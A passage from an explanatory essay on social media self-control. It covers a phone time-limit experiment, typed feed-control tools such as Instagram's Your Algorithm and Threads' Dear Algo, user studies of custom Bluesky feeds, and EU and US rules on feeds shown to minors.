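The limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Applied to participants' earlier habits, the limits they chose would have removed 44 minutes a day from Facebook, browsers, YouTube and Instagram alone. Participants kept at most about half of the restriction they had chosen, mainly because they asked for extra time when they reached a limit. They also moved about 12 of the 22 minutes to other apps, where they were less likely to have set limits.

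When people set a limit for themselves, they give a behavioral signal that expresses an intention. The limit is stronger evidence than a film saved to My List, because the person who sets it gives something up. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, setting the limit and overriding it would both count as choices, and they would conflict just as the subscriber's Sunday and Thursday choices do.

The delays add a choice between those two. Someone who has to wait 20 minutes for more Instagram is deciding about the near future, and the temptation may fade while she waits. If it fades quickly, even a short wait should bring her decision closer to the one she would make in advance, while still letting her back in when she has a good reason. Allcott and colleagues are comparing the delays in separate work. Meta's "Daily Time Limit" is only a reminder.

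### How much use comes from self-control problems

The 22 minutes understate the role of self-control if using an app today makes people want it more next week. To measure this, Allcott and colleagues offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the rest. After the payments ended, they still used them 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

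The payments also make it possible to estimate temptation in dollars. If $2.50 an hour reduces use by 56 minutes a day and the response is proportional, about $1 an hour would reduce it by 22 minutes, the same reduction the limits produced. The researchers' model treats the limits as removing all temptation, so in that model temptation is roughly equivalent to a subsidy of $1 an hour that people receive only in the moment.

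The model then adds the effect of habit. Someone who permanently stopped overusing the apps would use them less this month partly because she used them less last month. These carry-over effects roughly double the estimate, to 48 minutes a day. The researchers conclude that self-control problems account for 31% of use.

The 48-minute figure is much less certain than the 22 minutes, which the experiment observed directly. If habits work as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Participants' resolve may have weakened as their habits did, and the two changes may have offset each other. But the experiment didn't show anyone settling 48 minutes a day below their old level.

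The effect also varies widely between people. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. At the start of the study, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. The participants were volunteers, and the study ran during the first months of the pandemic, before short videos dominated many feeds. Weighting the sample to resemble American adults raises the estimate.

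### Typing a request

Since late 2025, several platforms have added controls that, unlike time limits, let people describe what they want to see. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced "Your Algorithm", which shows people an AI-written summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them type in topics they want more or less of. Instagram introduced the tool for Reels in December 2025 and extended it to its Explore page in April 2026 and its main feed in June. A post that appears because of one of these topics may carry a label such as "From Running".

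On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a user can change her feed for three days by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants to see more or less of (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). Other people can repost her request to apply it to their own feeds. Meta launched the feature in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Because requests are public, people may hesitate to make the ones that matter most to them, such as asking for fewer posts about dieting or gambling.

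YouTube lets signed-in users in the United States write a prompt that creates a private custom feed on the home page. One example on its help page is "Help me unwind after work with guided meditations under 10 minutes." Each user can have one custom feed at a time, and the prompt expires after 30 days of inactivity. YouTube still describes the feature as experimental.

The social network Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds that other users have built. Building one used to require code, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky's new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). Attie, a separate app, builds a feed from a written description. Bluesky's Jay Graber unveiled it in March 2026, when it was open only to invited users. She wrote in a blog post that using it "feels more like having a conversation than configuring software," according to Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an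 AI assistant*.

On Threads and YouTube, a request gives people a chance to show interest in something, and what they do next largely determines whether they keep seeing it. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that if people engage with a lot of the posts they asked for, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them such posts. On YouTube, the videos someone watches in a custom feed may influence their main recommendations.

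A three-day limit suits Meta's example of someone who wants more posts during a live basketball game, because that wish ends with the game. It suits a resolution less well. A user who asked for history posts on Sunday afternoon would lose them on Wednesday afternoon unless her behavior or a new request brought them back. Requests to see less of something are also hard to confirm through behavior, because people can't engage with posts that are no longer there. If someone asks for fewer gambling posts, her earlier clicks on such posts may still count in the main ranking.

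### Do people stay with what they ask for?

Writing the request is hard. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe thought AI assistants might make controls more popular, but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences.

People also leave things out when they describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built custom Bluesky feeds in two ways. For one feed, a participant described what she wanted, and for the other, an interactive interview led her through gaps and unusual cases she might not have thought of. Participants significantly preferred the feeds based on interviews. So a written request leaves out some of what the writer would say if someone questioned her for a few minutes. The interviews may have uncovered wishes that people already had or helped them form new ones, and the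 preference for the resulting feeds fits either explanation.

In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) watched people build feeds from real Bluesky posts. Seven people tried an early version of the tool, which let them filter posts by author or keyword and give some posts more weight than others. One narrowed a science feed to posts containing "education", then widened it by adding "student" and found unexpected relevant posts. Another avoided filters for fear of missing something.

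The participants usually planned the filters that brought posts in, but they almost always created the filters that kept posts out immediately after seeing something they disliked. Goyal and colleagues say that these reactive filters create "preference debt", because they accumulate and users later have to remove the ones that no longer match what they want.

In a second study, ten people compared three versions with progressively more controls. Pressing a button on a single post doesn't give a reason, and seven participants found that the system had wrongly guessed why they reacted. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work, and people's trust depended more on whether they could see the effect of a request and correct mistakes. Goyal and colleagues also describe a study of Bonsai, another system that builds Bluesky feeds from written goals. Its participants valued seeing how their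 feeds worked, but found that deliberately building one took more effort than ordinary scrolling.

These studies of people making feeds were small, and sessions in the first Pilot study lasted about an hour, so they give little evidence on whether people would still be reading the feeds they had made a month later. The phone-limit experiment is the best guide, though it restricted time and not content. Most people kept their chosen limits for weeks but often overrode them. If written requests work the same way, people will leave them in place but regularly scroll past what they asked for, and a system that treats the scrolling as a correction will gradually undo the request.

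### Laws that treat the signals differently

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. In its summary, the Commission advises platforms to "prioritise explicit signals from children over behavioural signals" and to give children more control of their feeds.

The guidelines allow platforms to use behavioral signals under some conditions. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), platforms may rely on "implicit engagement-based signals" only when this is in the child's best interests. A law firm's summary, A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms* (2025), gives a looser condition, that the platform must have assessed whether using these signals is in the child's best interests. The firm counts watch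 time and click-through rates among the signals, and adds that recommenders shouldn't capture all or most of what minors do on a platform. Children should also be able to reset their feeds.

Following the guidelines is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025), although the children's charity 5Rights says that platforms "must" do these things. The Commission will use the guidelines as a benchmark for whether a platform complies with Article 28(1) of the Act. Micro and small companies are exempt.

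Putting explicit signals first works only if children provide some. If they use controls as rarely as other people do, a platform that follows the guidelines will have few explicit signals for most of them. It could ask children what they want, through surveys or a list of topics at sign-up, or it could argue that likes are explicit, which would let it keep much of its existing ranking.

Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled long-run preferences about social media and may therefore show little demand for tools like time limits. A 13-year-old who types "more makeup videos" has given an explicit signal, but it may reflect no more thought than her watch time does.

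New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, instead bars platforms from serving algorithmically curated feeds to users under 18 without parental consent, as Allcott and colleagues summarize it. California passed a similar law, SB 976, the same year. Both laws define the restricted feeds as ones that select or rank posts using information associated with the user or her device. They exempt posts that the user "expressly and unambiguously requested" and posts from accounts or groups she subscribes to, provided that the platform doesn't use other information about her to choose among them. A chronological feed of accounts she follows is therefore allowed.

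A typed topic is a harder case. "More posts about basketball" is an explicit request, but it doesn't name specific posts, and a platform that stores it is keeping information about the user. Read literally, the two American laws might restrict a feed built on Your Algorithm or Dear Algo almost as much as one built on watch time. The EU guidelines would encourage a feed built on these tools. The American laws mainly distinguish feeds that use personal data from feeds that don't, and a feed based on stated wishes can be either.

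The main legal objection is that arranging a feed is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as protected expression, but did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users act online. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, then challenged California's law. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block the feed rules as a whole, because whether a feed counts as expression depends on how it works. It did block a provision that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, a setting Meta had tested in Project Daisy.

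A feed that ranks by behavior alone may therefore have the weakest claim to protection as speech. The claim may be stronger if the feed also applies the company's judgments about quality. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and she published proposed rules in September 2025.

There are also practical objections to treating minors differently. Platforms have to identify minors, which may mean collecting more data about everyone. Removing personalized ranking can also remove protections. In the 2020 election experiments, chronological feeds showed adults more posts from untrustworthy sources.

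Juries may also influence feed design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million, in the first of thousands of social media addiction suits to reach trial. Allcott and colleagues warn that both regulation and litigation need a way to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones, and they propose judging by the choices people make in advance. An entertaining feature makes people want to allow themselves more time tomorrow, while an addictive one makes them want to restrict it.

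A platform could test that distinction by asking a random sample of users each evening whether they want autoplay on or off for the next day, then giving half of them what they chose. If most people asked for it to be off and watched more whenever it was on, autoplay would count as addictive for them. Many people would probably leave it on. The platform would have to ask the question without a default, or the answers would reflect the same inertia as the like-count setting.
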